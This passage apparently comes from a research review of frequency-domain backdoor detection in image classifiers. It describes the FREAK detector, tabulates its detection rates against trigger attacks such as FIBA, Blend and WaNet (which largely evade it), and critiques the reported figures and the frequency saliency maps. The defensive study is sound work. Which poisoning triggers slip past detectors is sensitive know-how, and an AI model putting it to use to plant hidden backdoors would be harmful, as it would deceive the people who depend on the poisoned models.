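3. It measures how far the maps of 128 other clean images are from the reference. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.
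4. It fits a normal distribution to these distances and calculates how likely each clean distance is under it, using the logarithm of the probability density.
5. For a new image, it calculates the same log-likelihood. It flags the image if the result is more than one standard deviation from the average for the clean images.

FREAK needs just 160 clean images and no examples of triggers, whereas the original DCT detector for CIFAR-10 was trained on 50,000 clean images and the same number of altered ones.

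Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK on ImageNet with 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean images. The first three attacks in the table are frequency-based, meaning the attacker designs the trigger in the frequency domain. CYO comes from *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), and two of FREAK's designers also created that attack.

| Attack | Detection rate (%) | FPR (%) |
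|---|---|---|
| CYO | 99.25 | 1.56 |
| FTrojan | 100 | 1.39 |
| FIBA | 90.15 | 5.31 |
| BadNets | 96.60 | 2.73 |
| SIG | 84.51 | 4.74 |
| Blend | 9.11 | 3.91 |
| WaNet | 2.34 | 1.95 |

FREAK did less well against FIBA, which alters low frequencies. Hammoud and colleagues explain that a model also uses low frequencies to classify ordinary pictures, so its sensitivity changes less when the trigger is present. If 1% of incoming images carried a trigger, about 42% of the images FREAK flagged would be poisoned with FTrojan, but only 15% with FIBA.

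FREAK caught most of SIG's striped images, while the DCT detector in the VDC study flagged striped ImageNet-100 images about as often as clean ones. Hammoud and colleagues attribute FREAK's result to the stripes' high frequency. But if they used the usual six waves, the frequency was low for images of this size. The model may instead have become sensitive to the few frequencies in which the stripes are concentrated.

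Blend shows the opposite pattern. The original DCT detectors caught at least 96% of blended images, but FREAK caught 9%. A blended picture contains many frequencies, as ordinary photographs do, so it may change the image's spectrum without much effect on which frequencies the model is most sensitive to. WaNet defeated both methods. Hammoud and colleagues didn't test the smooth trigger, and they acknowledge covering only a fraction of the attacks designed in pixel space.

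#### How far to trust the percentages

The reported rates don't quite match the test the paper describes. With 5,000 images in each group, every rate would be a multiple of 0.02%, but 99.25% and 1.39% are not. Several other rates, including both for WaNet, are multiples of 1/256. If the WaNet test used only 256 images per group, FREAK flagged six warped images and five clean ones. The paper also gives the poison rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another.

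The false positive rates are lower than the threshold rule would suggest. If the distances really followed a normal distribution, a clean image would be flagged when its distance was more than

$$\sqrt{1+\sqrt2}\approx 1.55$$

standard deviations from the mean, which happens about 12% of the time. The reported rates are between 1.4% and 5.3%. A few extreme clean images may have widened the fitted distribution and made the rule stricter than intended. A defender would therefore need to measure the FPR on spare clean images instead of calculating it from the threshold.

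#### Is the backdoor responsible?

Hammoud and colleagues map the frequencies that most influence a clean model on clean images, and backdoored models on both clean and triggered images. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger greatly shifts these frequencies. This shift is more direct evidence about the model than an image's spectrum is.

But a trigger changes both the image and the model's answer, and either change could shift the gradients. A comparison with a clean model given triggered images is missing. If that model's map shifted in the same way, the shift would come from the unusual image and not from a learned backdoor. Testing clean images of the target class would also show whether predicting that label is enough to change the map. If either the image or the label explained the shift, FREAK could still be a useful detector, but its maps would be weaker evidence of how the backdoor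 works.

### The frequency saliency map

A saliency map shows which parts of an input, usually areas of a picture, contribute most to a model's answer. Wu and colleagues added a version for frequencies to the first release of BackdoorBench in 2022. It shows how much each frequency contributes to the prediction, so it could help a researcher check whether a backdoored model uses the artifacts found in a spectrum.

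The map has not yet settled that question. The main texts of the 2022 paper and the 2024 version present it as a tool and report no findings about the frequencies that backdoored models rely on. In the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues list it among 18 analysis tools and add FREAK to the defences in their software. Their published analyses of backdoored models use other tools, such as measurements of neuron activations.

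The software includes 20 attacks, which would allow a much broader comparison than the one in the FREAK paper. A researcher could compute maps for clean and triggered versions of the same images, using both a backdoored and a clean model. Repeating this for patches, warps and smooth triggers would show whether the models rely on the same frequencies each time or learn whichever ones the trigger changes.

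*Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* favours the second possibility. It reports that convolutional networks learn to recognize triggered images by memorizing how the trigger's changes are distributed over the spectrum. It also finds that high-frequency components are more susceptible to perturbations than low-frequency ones. This agrees with Qiao and colleagues' filtering results, in which even mild JPEG compression disabled FTrojan but left the low-frequency trigger working on nine images in ten.
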